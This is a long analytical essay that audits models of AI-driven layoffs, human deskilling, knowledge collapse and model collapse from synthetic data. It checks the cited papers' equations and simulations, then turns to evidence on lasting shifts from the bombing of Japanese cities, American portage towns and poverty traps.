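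The loops in the model's extensions are balancing. In one extension, wages fall as firms automate, which shrinks the saving from replacing people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven competing firms, where the wage falls by half a percent for every 1 percent of tasks automated. The firms automate about 44 percent of their tasks, compared with 65 percent at a fixed wage. That is still more than the 26 percent that is best for joint profit, but the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 18. In another extension, AI produces more per task, so firms also automate to take sales from one another. Falling demand weakens that motive, because a share of a smaller market is worth less.

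The paper's equations don't produce the "boundless productivity and zero demand" that its introduction describes as the result of firms automating. In the equations, output is constant and demand never falls below A, even if every worker loses their job and recovers none of the lost income. In the worked example, full automation cuts spending by 35 percent.

The paper proves that firms that behave as its equations specify will automate more than is best for their joint profit. The proofs can't show that real firms behave this way, and they don't address a collapse that builds over time, so a journalist would be wrong to call the paper a mathematical proof that AI layoffs will wreck the economy. The paper describes its contribution as identifying a vulnerability, not diagnosing a crisis already under way, but it is much less cautious when it claims that "no market force can break" the trap.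 Fortune's use of "prove" for the opposite side is also too strong, because data on current employment can't settle what more capable AI would do.

### Where the money goes

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing the model on customer support, but customer support workers buy hardly any customer support. If they spent 5 percent of their income on it, competing firms would automate about 70 percent of their tasks and cooperating firms 66.5 percent. Other industries would lose most of the spending. The harm would still exist, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out, but firms in one industry would have little reason to prevent it.

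Half of income is more plausible if the "industry" is the whole economy, but then owners' purchases also fall within it. Proposition 10 of the paper therefore includes spending by owners of part of their profits on the product. Without integration costs, automation stops reducing demand once owners spend a share of at least ℓ/s, which is one half in the worked example. If AI saves less than the spending it destroys, the required share exceeds one, so owners' spending can't prevent the fall in demand in the cases where automation does most harm.

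Once the proof includes integration costs, over-automation no longer ends when owners spend half their profits. With k at 1, competing firms would still automate 63.6 percent of their tasks, while automating 35 percent would maximize joint profit. The gap would close completely only if owners spent all their profits on the product. So the central result holds up against this objection better than the proposition alone suggests.

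A stronger objection to the model is that firms pay for AI and its integration, but the people who receive this money never spend any of it on the product. In the worked example, competing firms pay 0.20 per task for AI and 0.22 for integration. The total of 0.42 is nearly as large as the 0.47 that workers lose.

If the recipients spent half of this money on the product, as workers do, joint profit would be highest with full automation, while competing firms would stop at about 72 percent. The model would then show too little automation instead of too much. If only the payments for AI came back as spending, competing firms would automate 68 percent, and the best rate for joint profit would be 50 percent. Half is a generous assumption, because much of the money would go to the owners of AI companies, and some integration costs are disruption that nobody gets paid for. But whether the model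 shows too much or too little automation depends on where the money goes, so applying it to a real economy requires an estimate of where that is.

### Lower prices and real consumption

Because output is fixed, the firms sell as much after the layoffs as before. The lost demand instead lowers the price, from 1 to 0.77 in the worked example. Workers buy 35 of every 100 units instead of 50, and other buyers get the rest. The paper adds up workers' incomes and owners' profits in money, so it leaves out what those other buyers gain from the lower price.

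Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that measuring in dollars understates the gain in real consumption when AI produces more per task, because prices fall and each dollar buys more. They claim that more productive AI worsens over-automation, but they don't claim that it lowers overall welfare.

The difference can be large. In the worked example, if AI makes 1.5 units per task, competing firms automate about 88 percent of their tasks, and owners end up 0.08 per task worse off than without AI. But the firms produce 44 percent more, and the price falls by more than half. Workers can buy 40 units for every 100 tasks, up from 35 when AI was less productive but still below the 50 they could buy before AI.

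The paper proposes looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs. In the worked example with ordinary AI, profits rise slightly, so rising profits would not refute the model. Falling profits would not confirm it either, because layoffs and falling profits also occur together in ordinary recessions. A better test would compare automation in industries with many competitors and industries with few, after similar AI tools became available to both. The model predicts more automation where there are more competitors.

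### Chen's boundary between adjustment and collapse

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tries to model the missing spiral. The paper is a stress test, meaning that it asks what would happen under severe assumptions without claiming that they are likely. Its main equation describes how fast labour's share of national income changes:

change in labour's share = −d·f − βπ + ρ

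The first term is direct replacement of people by AI, where d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated and f is the strength of replacement. The second term is the feedback. When demand falls short of what firms expected, the shortfall π reduces their profits and they adopt more AI, and β is the strength of this response. The last term, ρ, is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people.

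This closes the loop, but only while sales keep falling short of what firms expect. A firm that correctly expects sales to fall by 10 percent has no shortfall in this equation and no extra reason to automate. Firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* foresee everything and there is no spiral, while Chen's spiral requires firms to keep overestimating demand as it falls.

The model has three possible outcomes. Labour's share holds up if reinstatement keeps pace with replacement. If reinstatement falls behind, the share settles at a lower level when AI capability grows more slowly than a critical rate, and collapses toward zero when it grows faster. Chen gives a formula for the critical rate and a proof that it separates the last two outcomes.

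The proof examines a small deviation from the steady state. Its growth rate, called an eigenvalue, must be negative for the deviation to die out. In the version of March 2026, the proof gives the eigenvalue as

−[d·f′ − ρ′ + βc̄]

where f′ measures how strongly faster AI growth increases replacement, ρ′ measures how reinstatement responds to AI capability, and c̄ is the share of wages that workers spend. With Chen's own values, d·f′ is 0.12, βc̄ is 0.255 and ρ′ is close to zero, so the eigenvalue is about −0.37. Doubling d·f′ changes it to about −0.49, which makes the deviation die out faster. According to the printed formula, stronger replacement of people therefore makes the steady state more stable. The accompanying text says the reverse, that stability requires d·f′ not to be too large.

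The other signs in the formula also contradict the argument. Feedback from falling demand helps prevent the collapse it is supposed to drive, and a stronger reinstatement response makes collapse more likely. Chen says the critical rate comes from setting the eigenvalue to zero, but doing so with the printed eigenvalue doesn't give the printed critical rate.

The proof may have a deeper problem than a misplaced sign. Stability depends on how replacement changes when labour's share changes, but f′ describes how replacement changes when AI grows faster. Falling wages could act as a restoring force by making people cheaper relative to AI, but the eigenvalue has no term for this. The proof as printed does not establish the boundary, though Chen refers readers to an online appendix for the full derivation, which could supply a missing step.

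The simulations don't match the boundary either. The formula for the critical rate, without reinstatement, is

(1 − βc̄)/(βc̄) × f′ = (0.745/0.255) × 0.15 ≈ 0.44

Reinstatement raises the critical rate slightly. In Chen's example of explosive collapse, AI capability grows at 0.40 a year, which is below the critical rate. At 0.20, less than half the critical rate, labour's share still falls toward zero if the government does nothing. Either the simulations use something other than this formula, or the formula is wrong.

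Chen acknowledges that one assumption also makes the feedback stronger than the evidence suggests. In the equations, the share of wages that workers spend and the share of profits that owners spend must add up to 100 percent, so if workers spend 85 percent, owners spend 15. Empirical estimates for owners are between 30 and 40 percent. At 35 percent, moving a dollar from wages to profits would cut spending by 50 cents instead of 70.

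Chen also runs the model 2,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers. In the median run, reinstatement absorbs the displacement and there is no crisis. In about 14 percent of runs, demand falls short by more than 30 percent. That share depends on the ranges chosen for each number and on equations whose stability remains unproven, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

### Predictions that could fail

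The paper is more useful for its eleven predictions, each with a condition that would count against it. The table lists the predictions most relevant to layoffs and spending.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Wages stagnate or unemployment rises in white-collar jobs exposed to AI | Exposed jobs have faster wage growth or lower unemployment than others through 2028 |
| Consumption falls mainly among people with high incomes | The fall is even across income groups, or larger among people with low incomes |
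| Money changes hands more slowly while GDP grows | The speed is stable or rises while GDP grows |
| Prices in AI-exposed industries fall too little to make up for lower wages | Prices fall by more than wages do, so real incomes rise |
| New tasks for people don't keep pace with displacement | Jobs that complement AI absorb workers as quickly as in earlier waves of automation |
| Borrowers with excellent credit fall behind on mortgages in technology centres | Their rate of late payment is at or below the national average |

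The prediction about income groups is among the most informative. Chen's central estimate is that the top fifth of American earners account for 59 percent of consumer spending, and many of them do work that AI can do. In most recessions, some other group's spending falls further, so a fall that began with top earners would be unusual and would support the claim that AI layoffs are reducing demand. However, a stock-market crash could produce a similar pattern.

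The prediction about money is much weaker. The speed at which money changes hands in the United States fell by 36 percent between 1997 and 2025, mostly before generative AI existed, so any further fall may have nothing to do with AI. The prediction about exposed jobs has a similar problem, because Chen finds that wages in those jobs were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019.

None of the eleven predictions tests whether falling sales lead firms to automate more. A researcher could test this link by finding firms that lost sales for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the closure of a large local employer, and comparing their later spending on AI with that of similar firms whose sales did not fall. If the firms that lost sales did not automate faster, AI could still cause heavy layoffs, but those layoffs would not lead to more automation in the way that CitriniResearch and Chen describe.

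### Four questions for any model

A reader can audit a model of this kind with a spreadsheet and some patience.

1. Is there a loop? Change the final effect by hand and see whether the original cause responds. In a model of layoffs, halve consumer demand and check whether firms automate more, less or the same amount.
2. What is held fixed? List the quantities that the equations take as given, then follow each payment to the person who receives it. If money leaves the model without becoming anyone's income, find out how the result changes when they spend it.
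3. Which assumption carries the result? Replace the assumptions one at a time with plausible alternatives until the conclusion weakens or reverses. Then look for evidence about the assumption that made the difference.
4. Does the algebra support the words? Put numbers into each formula, increase whatever the text calls dangerous, and check that the outcome gets worse. If there is a threshold, calculate it and see on which side each scenario falls.

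A model without a loop can still describe a serious harm. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, workers lose nearly half their income in a single round. The distinction matters because compensation and retraining can address a single loss after it has happened, while a spiral would have to be stopped before it passed a threshold.

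## Checking models of lost skill and knowledge

A bookkeeper who lets software check the accounts gets less practice at finding errors. After a year she may find fewer of them herself, and so leave more of the checking to the software. As a signed chain, the claim is

delegation → (−) practice → (+) skill → (−) delegation

Two of the links are negative, so the loop is reinforcing. A second version concerns shared knowledge. If bookkeepers stop working through hard cases and writing down what they learned, new bookkeepers and AI systems trained on people's writing have less to learn from.

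Several papers from 2026 express these claims as equations with a threshold. The questions used to check the layoff models apply here too, especially whether the effects feed back into their cause and which assumption the result depends on.

### Capacity that is hard to rebuild

Battu models adaptive capacity, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. His equations produce the same pattern as *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, with two stable states up to a critical intensity of AI use. With his values, the amount of exploring that people do for themselves, s, falls as AI intensity a rises from 0 to 1:

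s = 0.85 − 0.6a

Capacity z then changes at the rate

dz/dt = 4sz^γ(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity that exploring builds, and the second is the capacity that people lose through disuse. The threshold depends on γ, which Battu assumes is greater than 1 and sets to 2. With γ above 1, each remaining unit of capacity contributes less to rebuilding as capacity shrinks, but decays at the same rate. Below the threshold, people therefore lose capacity faster than exploring rebuilds it. If γ is 1, each unit's contribution doesn't shrink in this way, and the threshold disappears.

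| AI intensity | Threshold (γ = 2) | High state (γ = 2) | Only stable state (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | none | none, capacity falls to 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | none | none, capacity falls to 0 | 0.25 |

At an intensity of 0.6, changing one exponent, γ, turns a total loss into a loss of about a quarter. Battu chose a higher exponent because, he argues, practice teaches more when there are mentors, routines and earlier competence to build on. That is plausible, but he cites no measurement of γ. He chose the other values too, and says his figures are not calibrated estimates. The critical intensity of 0.583 therefore applies only to his example, and nobody knows how much real AI use it would correspond to.

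The lock-in is also weaker than it sounds. With γ at 2 and no AI, the threshold is about 0.05, so a society that gave up AI would recover unless it had already lost more than about 95 percent of its capacity.

A smaller loss could still do harm, because capacity matters most when the work changes. In Battu's model, the chance of escaping an obsolete routine falls exponentially as capacity shrinks. If a team had roughly a one in ten chance of escaping each year, halving its capacity would reduce that to about one in a hundred. Measuring the team's output on familiar work might not reveal the drop.

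In the core model, AI intensity is set from outside, so the bookkeeper's loop is missing: losing capacity doesn't lead anyone to use more AI. The threshold comes from a different loop, in which capacity helps to rebuild capacity. Battu mentions adding the bookkeeper's loop as an extension. He also points out that the result reverses if AI makes people explore more, for example by having them give a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

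### A critical capability of 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* does include the link from lost skill to delegation. In simpler notation, its equations for human skill H and the share of tasks delegated D are

dH/dt = L(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − FHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[A(K − H) + PD]

In the model, people learn at rate L from the tasks they still do and forget at rate F in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when the machine's capability K exceeds their own skill and when their peers delegate. The parameter A sets how strongly they respond to the gap between K and their skill, and P sets how strongly they respond to their peers.

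The threshold comes from the second equation, which drives delegation toward either nothing or everything, and people who delegate everything never practise. If delegation instead stayed fixed at any level below 100%, skill would settle at a single value regardless of where it started.

The paper's main result is a critical capability (K) near 0.85. In its simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, average skill ends above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, at 0.59 when K is 0.85, and at 0.16 when K is 0.90. The equations, however, keep their skilled state until K reaches 1. The paper attributes the difference to random fluctuations that push people over the threshold early.

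The critical capability of 0.85 also depends partly on how skilled people are assumed to be at the start. With the paper's baseline values, A and P are both 0.5, so delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. At a K of 0.85, K + D is 0.95, so they delegate more from the first step, even without random fluctuations. If they started with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2 percent of their tasks, K + D would be 0.87, and they would stay skilled with the same machine.

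The paper fitted one parameter, the forgetting rate, to data, using a single number from each of four fields. For example, students who had practised with GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17 percent lower in an exam without it than classmates who had practised without AI, which gives a rate of −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.047 per session. But the students who used GPT-4 may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. In aviation, 38 percent of pilots failed a test, and the paper treats this as a 38 percent loss of skill.

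The paper's larger fit, to PISA mathematics scores, uses only the first equation and takes internet adoption as given, so it doesn't test whether lost skill leads to more delegation. The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its decay rates but not the threshold, which it calls a hypothesis.

The paper also claims that the loss is practically irreversible, and that regaining half of all skill from nothing would take about 2,000 steps even without AI. Solving the first equation with the paper's values gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8. Falling from full skill to 1 percent takes about 150 steps under complete delegation, so recovery wouldn't be slower than the decline. People stay in the bad state because they keep delegating while a better machine is available.

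In the simulations with K at 0.9, keeping 20 percent of tasks free of AI raises final skill by 92 percent, from 0.159 to 0.305. The percentage is misleading on its own, because people still lose most of their skill, which starts at about 0.8, and end well below the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5. More practice preserves more skill in this model, but of the policies simulated, only keeping 40 percent of tasks free of AI passed the threshold, at 0.528.

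GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 on the paper's measure, which compares AI with experts on four tests, and later models scored higher. These scores aren't yet evidence for or against the prediction, because a step in the simulation has no fixed length and the collapse could be due next year or in fifty years.

### Knowledge that everyone draws on

The best-developed model of the second version is in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She benefits from what she learns about the patient but hardly at all from what she adds to general knowledge, so that addition is an externality.

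AI that gives accurate advice about the patient saves her the effort of learning, so she no longer contributes to general knowledge. General knowledge also makes learning worthwhile, because the details of a case mean little to someone who knows no medicine. As general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn, and it shrinks further. This happens because each generation learns less than the last, and it doesn't require anyone to forget anything, whereas the decline in *The enrichment paradox* does.

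If X is the precision of general knowledge and e is each person's effort, the next generation inherits

X(next) = 1/[Σ² + 1/(X + λe)]

where λ is how much effort adds to the shared stock and Σ² is how quickly the world makes old knowledge out of date. Whether this leads to a trap depends on the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero knowledge is a stable state only if this elasticity exceeds 4.

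The number comes from comparing effort with the loss it must make up each generation when little knowledge (X) is left. That loss is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of E, effort is proportional to X^(E/2). If knowledge halves, the loss to be made up falls to a quarter. If E is 2, effort only halves, which is more than enough to make up the loss, and knowledge recovers. If E is 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. If E is 4, effort also falls to a quarter, so the two balance.

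Above 4, there are two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, until AI becomes so accurate that only the state with none remains. Below 4, there is no trap, but the steady state still moves as AI improves, so knowledge settles at a lower level, approaching zero in the extreme.

An elasticity of 4 is high. A 10 percent fall in the reward for learning would have to cut effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity, and they expect it to vary. Doctors and engineers have to keep learning to hold a licence and avoid being sued, while someone choosing a pension may stop learning as soon as the machine gives a good answer. The value of 4 also depends on how the model defines success, so a real elasticity of 3 wouldn't by itself rule out a trap.

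The policy advice depends on this elasticity, which has not been measured. A summary by the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to bring public knowledge back above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. If the elasticity is below 4, the model has no tipping point, so that reason for a moratorium doesn't apply. A cap could still raise welfare in the model, because beyond some level of accuracy people lose more from the decline in general knowledge than they gain from better advice.

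Changing the basic model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge can also reverse the result. Kallel and El Louadi object that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added a great deal to biology. In their simplified version of the model, general knowledge rises as AI improves if AI contributes enough. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a weaker form of this in an extension where AI generates some new data without human effort. Their main conclusions still hold as long as such data are an imperfect substitute for human learning, but even the low state then retains some knowledge. The dispute is therefore about how much AI contributes, and neither side has an estimate.

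Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and that including them would change its stability results. The equation gives her objection some support, because effort and knowledge never fall to zero if a few older people keep learning and teaching regardless of the reward. There could still be a second stable state at a low level of knowledge, so these people would prevent total collapse but not necessarily a large decline.

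The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. That fits the first half of the mechanism. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, and a count of public questions can't show whether they did. Nobody has shown that AI advice itself will eventually get worse in fields where people stop contributing, which is the model's most distinctive prediction.

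### Models that learn from their own output

A related claim is that AI systems will degrade as they train on text written by other AI systems. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases first and then degenerate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that error stays bounded if developers add the synthetic data to the old data instead of replacing the old data.

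A small example shows why it matters whether earlier data are kept. Suppose a program estimates the average height of adults from 100 measurements, and the standard deviation of heights is known to be 10 centimetres. The program's typical error is 1 centimetre. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, a second program estimates the average from those, and so on. If each program uses only the latest batch, the errors accumulate, and after 100 rounds the typical error is 10 centimetres. If each program uses every batch so far, including the real one, each new batch has less influence than the last, and the typical error never exceeds 1.3 centimetres, however many rounds there are.

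More recent work has refined both results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for bell-shaped data under pure replacement, but also finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These findings are compatible, because a model could stop improving without getting worse. The 1 percent finding concerns whether errors keep growing from generation to generation, and the 0.1 percent finding concerns whether more data still make a model better.

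Developers also use synthetic data deliberately, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training language models on it alone. This need not be pure replacement in Shumailov's sense, because synthetic text can be rewritten human text, and developers can check it before using it. Anyone who predicts collapse from the share of synthetic text on the internet would have to show that developers discard the old data and don't filter the new data.

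Keeping old data doesn't solve the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. If a new disease appears in 2030, a person or a machine has to learn about it, because an archive of what doctors knew in 2020 contains nothing about it.

Whether AI improves learning also depends on how it passes knowledge back to people. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that pools people's beliefs and returns the result. In the model, if the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Systems trained on local or specialised data do improve learning.

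Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, try to join lost skill and degraded training data in one loop. Human thinking improves the data, better data improve the models, and the models affect human thinking. In their equations, however, human thinking depends only on how much people rely on AI, which is an input the equations don't determine. The loop's last link is therefore missing, because the models' capability has no effect on human thinking.

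The paper also claims that the good state becomes unstable once reliance passes a critical level. However, the printed equations have exactly one steady state for each level of reliance above zero, and it is always stable. In this model, more reliance lowers human thinking gradually, without a threshold. The paper presents the model as conceptual and places the critical level at the point where the simulated curve bends most sharply, but a curve can bend sharply without any change in which states are stable.

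### What experiments have measured

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent randomised trials, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Across three experiments with 1,222 people, they gave some participants an AI assistant, removed it without warning and compared how everyone performed without AI.

In the first experiment, participants solved 12 problems with fractions, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of the last three, against 74 percent in the control group. This gap probably overstates the effect of using AI. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and only weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers.

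The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before any of them had AI. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems and the control group solved 77 percent, a statistically significant difference. AI users also skipped more problems, 10 percent against 7, but that difference could be due to chance. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints is safer.

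Other trials had similar results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI and then did worse without it. A version that guided students instead of answering for them prevented most of this harm. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 programmers, those given AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that guarded assistance, like the version that guided students, can prevent losses but hasn't yet left people better at working alone than those who never had AI.

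These trials mostly measure failure to learn over minutes or a few sessions. The main evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI to help find precancerous growths called adenomas, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections to that study: it included only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after AI arrived differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly. *Brainrot* (2026) mentions that procedures were randomly assigned to take place with or without AI, but patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI arrived. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the decline, though it is a good reason to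 run a better one.

### The link back to delegation

Almost all of this evidence is about how delegation affects skill, which is the first part of the loop. To calculate the loop gain, researchers also need to know how much a loss of skill increases delegation. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which sets out the loop step by step, says that nobody has tested the whole loop by following people over time.

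The closest attempt is probably *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Its participants relied more and more on AI to judge news items, while their own ability to spot fake ones declined. Both trends fit the loop, but growing trust in the AI could explain them equally well. As people came to trust it more, they would ask it more often and practise less, even if losing skill did not affect how often they asked.

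In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. So an outside change, such as a lower price, can start a decline in skill, and if AI keeps getting cheaper, the decline could continue year after year without any reinforcing loop.

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives weak evidence against the return link. People who went on to ask the AI for answers had scored about the same on the first test as those who asked for hints or didn't use it. If lack of skill strongly drove delegation, the people who asked for answers should have scored lower. But the test had only three easy problems, so it could have missed a real difference.

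A better experiment would give a randomly chosen half of a group of AI users extra practice without AI, then offer everyone the same assistant. If the practised half delegated less, that would show that skill affects delegation, but whether delegation ran away would depend on the size of the effect. Suppose that 10 percentage points more delegation reduced people's skill by 5 points, and that this loss increased delegation by another 4 points. The gain would be 4 divided by 10, or 0.4, and an initial rise of 10 points would end at about 17. For a runaway, the same loss of skill would have to increase delegation by more than 10 points.

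Testing for lock-in requires a different design, and Battu proposes one. Researchers would bring several groups to the same level of AI use by different routes, some after a long period of heavy use, and then give them all unfamiliar problems to solve alone. If only present use matters, the groups should do equally well. If the former heavy users do worse, the researchers would retrain some of them and see whether the gap closes and stays closed after the training ends.

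## Testing for thresholds and lasting shifts in real societies

The models of layoffs and lost skill have thresholds only where someone chose equations that produce them. It is harder to find out whether a real society has one, because we see only the steady state it is in, not the others it might have settled in. If one town has full buses and its neighbour has empty ones, they may be in different steady states under the same conditions, or they may differ in some way nobody has measured.

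If a society had several stable states, though, we would expect to see large temporary shocks sometimes have permanent effects. Households or towns that start just above a threshold would move away from those that start just below it, and a slow change in conditions would occasionally cause a sudden jump. Researchers have looked for all three patterns, with mixed results.

### Bombed cities

A useful shock has to be temporary, large, and unrelated to how a place was already doing. It has to be large because a system with several stable states recovers from a small shock just as a system with one does. The American bombing of Japan near the end of the Second World War nearly meets these conditions. Bombers attacked 66 cities, and the median target lost half its buildings. Luck also affected which cities were hit. Nagasaki was hit with an atomic bomb because clouds hid the primary target, Kokura.

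Cities grow partly because firms and workers go where other firms and workers already are. If this reinforcing loop is strong enough, a city that loses half its buildings might never recover, because the people who left would have good reason to stay away.

Davis and Weinstein tested this on 303 Japanese cities in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). They estimated how much growth each city lost to the bombing between 1940 and 1947, and compared that with its growth afterwards. For every 10 percentage points of growth lost, a typical city gained about 10.5 extra points by 1960. Once they allowed for growth before the war, the gain was 7.6 points by 1960 and 10.3 by 1965. So the typical city regained its relative size within fifteen to twenty years. Government rebuilding money accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55 to 96 percent.

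However, most of the people who left were refugees, who may have just gone home. The average death rate in cities with casualties was only 1 percent. Davis and Weinstein respond with the cases of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 and 8.5 percent of the population. Returning refugees could not replace the dead, and fear of radiation gave others a reason to stay away. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer. This is a good response, but it relies on only two cities, and most residents of both survived.

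Geography could also explain the recovery. Tokyo lies on a large plain and Kyoto in a much smaller valley, so Tokyo would probably end up larger whatever happened in the war. But a plain doesn't determine whether a city makes metal goods or prints books. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) therefore examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities.

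To illustrate their test with invented numbers, suppose a city has 10 percent of an industry and bombing cuts that to 4 percent. If 10 is the only steady state, the city's share later rises by 6 points. If there is also a lower steady state at 3, with a threshold at 5, the share falls by another point, and a city cut to 2 percent would gain only one point. On a graph of wartime loss against later growth, cities should therefore lie along a single line if there is one steady state, and along separate parallel lines if there are several.

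The shocks were large. Japanese manufacturing output fell by 87 percent between 1941 and 1946. The damage also varied by industry within cities. In Nagoya, machinery output fell by more than 35 percent relative to the national industry between 1938 and 1948, while the city's share of metal production rose by 64 percent.

A reinforcing loop was also at work. By July 1945, undamaged factories in bombed cities had lost just over half their output since the previous October, compared with a quarter for factories in cities that had not been bombed. Firms evidently depended on nearby suppliers and customers. Manufacturing still recovered. In the ten cities that lost the most buildings per person, the median share of national manufacturing fell by nearly 25 percent by 1948, but the median change over the next two decades was a rise of 40 percent.

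Davis and Weinstein compared models with one to four steady states, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The model with one steady state scored best for total manufacturing and for the separate industries. For population, the model with two scored slightly better, but in its estimates the damaged cities ended up about 10 percent larger than the others. A threshold would leave them smaller, so Davis and Weinstein rejected that model.

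The result for separate industries is less firm than Davis and Weinstein's conclusion suggests. The scores differ by only 2 points, or odds of roughly seven to one in favour of a single steady state for somebody who began with no opinion. In the model with two steady states, the hardest-hit 15 percent of cases ended up about 35 percent smaller than they would otherwise have been. Davis and Weinstein reject this model partly because its lower steady state lies above the threshold that should separate it from the higher one, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could lie below. They suspect that the worst-hit places were slow to recover, which is plausible, but a slow recovery and a lower steady state are hard to tell apart on these data.

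The test also assumes that every city and industry has its threshold at the same proportional loss. And it can't rule out that cities recovered because people expected them to. If everyone expected Osaka to recover, people and firms would go back, and it would recover, just as a bank survives when depositors expect one another to leave their money in. A city could then have several possible steady states and still return to the old one after almost any disaster, because that is the one everyone expects.

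Overall recovery can hide lasting damage to parts of a society. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research on the firebombing of Tokyo, which found that inequalities within the city persisted for decades even though Tokyo as a whole recovered. The effects were modest, and some varied from year to year. A test for lock-in should therefore use the unit that the claim is about, whether that is the city, the district or the household.

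### Towns that outlived their purpose

American river towns provide a different test, because they outlasted their original advantage. In colonial Virginia, ocean-going ships could sail up the James River only as far as the falls, at what is now Richmond. Growers further inland sent their tobacco down in flat boats to meet the ships there, and merchants and later banks set up at the falls. By the middle of the nineteenth century, canals and railways had made the stop unnecessary, but the town remained.

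In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied many portages, places where travellers had to carry a boat or its cargo overland, across the American South, Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Many lie on the fall line, where rivers make their final drop to the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin compared these sites with places in the same river basins that have similar land and climate but never had a portage.

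They found a town or city at nearly every point where a river in the south-east crosses the fall line, including Philadelphia, Washington and Richmond. Sites with more land upstream, and so more trade in the past, are more densely populated today. These places reached their present density relative to other places in the early twentieth century, after portage had become obsolete, so they are not slowly declining.

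This looks like lock-in, but durable buildings could also explain it. If earlier residents left behind enough of them, people might stay to use them, and the town would shrink as the buildings wore out. Bleakley and Lin found little support for this. Only a small share of today's housing dates from before portage became obsolete, and that share is smaller at portage sites than elsewhere. Their evidence on transport links and social ties was similar. They can't exclude some other large investment, but they think it more likely that people want to live near other people and that the old portages determined where they gathered.

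The findings from Japan and America are compatible. Japanese cities survived bombing that destroyed buildings but left the harbours and plains. American cities survived after the railways removed the advantage of the falls, with their people and buildings still in place. Bleakley and Lin add that natural advantages differ more from place to place in Japan than in the fairly flat regions they studied, so geography may matter more in Japan.

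The portage towns show that a pattern can outlast its cause by a century, but not how large a shock would change it or that anyone is worse off because of it.

### A cow and a cart

The cities experienced shocks of many sizes, but nobody knew where a threshold might lie. Research on poverty has come closer to finding one.

A poverty trap is a low steady state for a household. A woman who works as a farm labourer or maid may earn too little to buy a cow, and without a cow she can't leave that work. The competing explanation is that poor people differ in ability or motivation and would drift back into poverty whatever anyone gave them. Under both explanations poor people stay poor, so the only way to tell which is right is to lift people over the supposed threshold and see whether they fall back.

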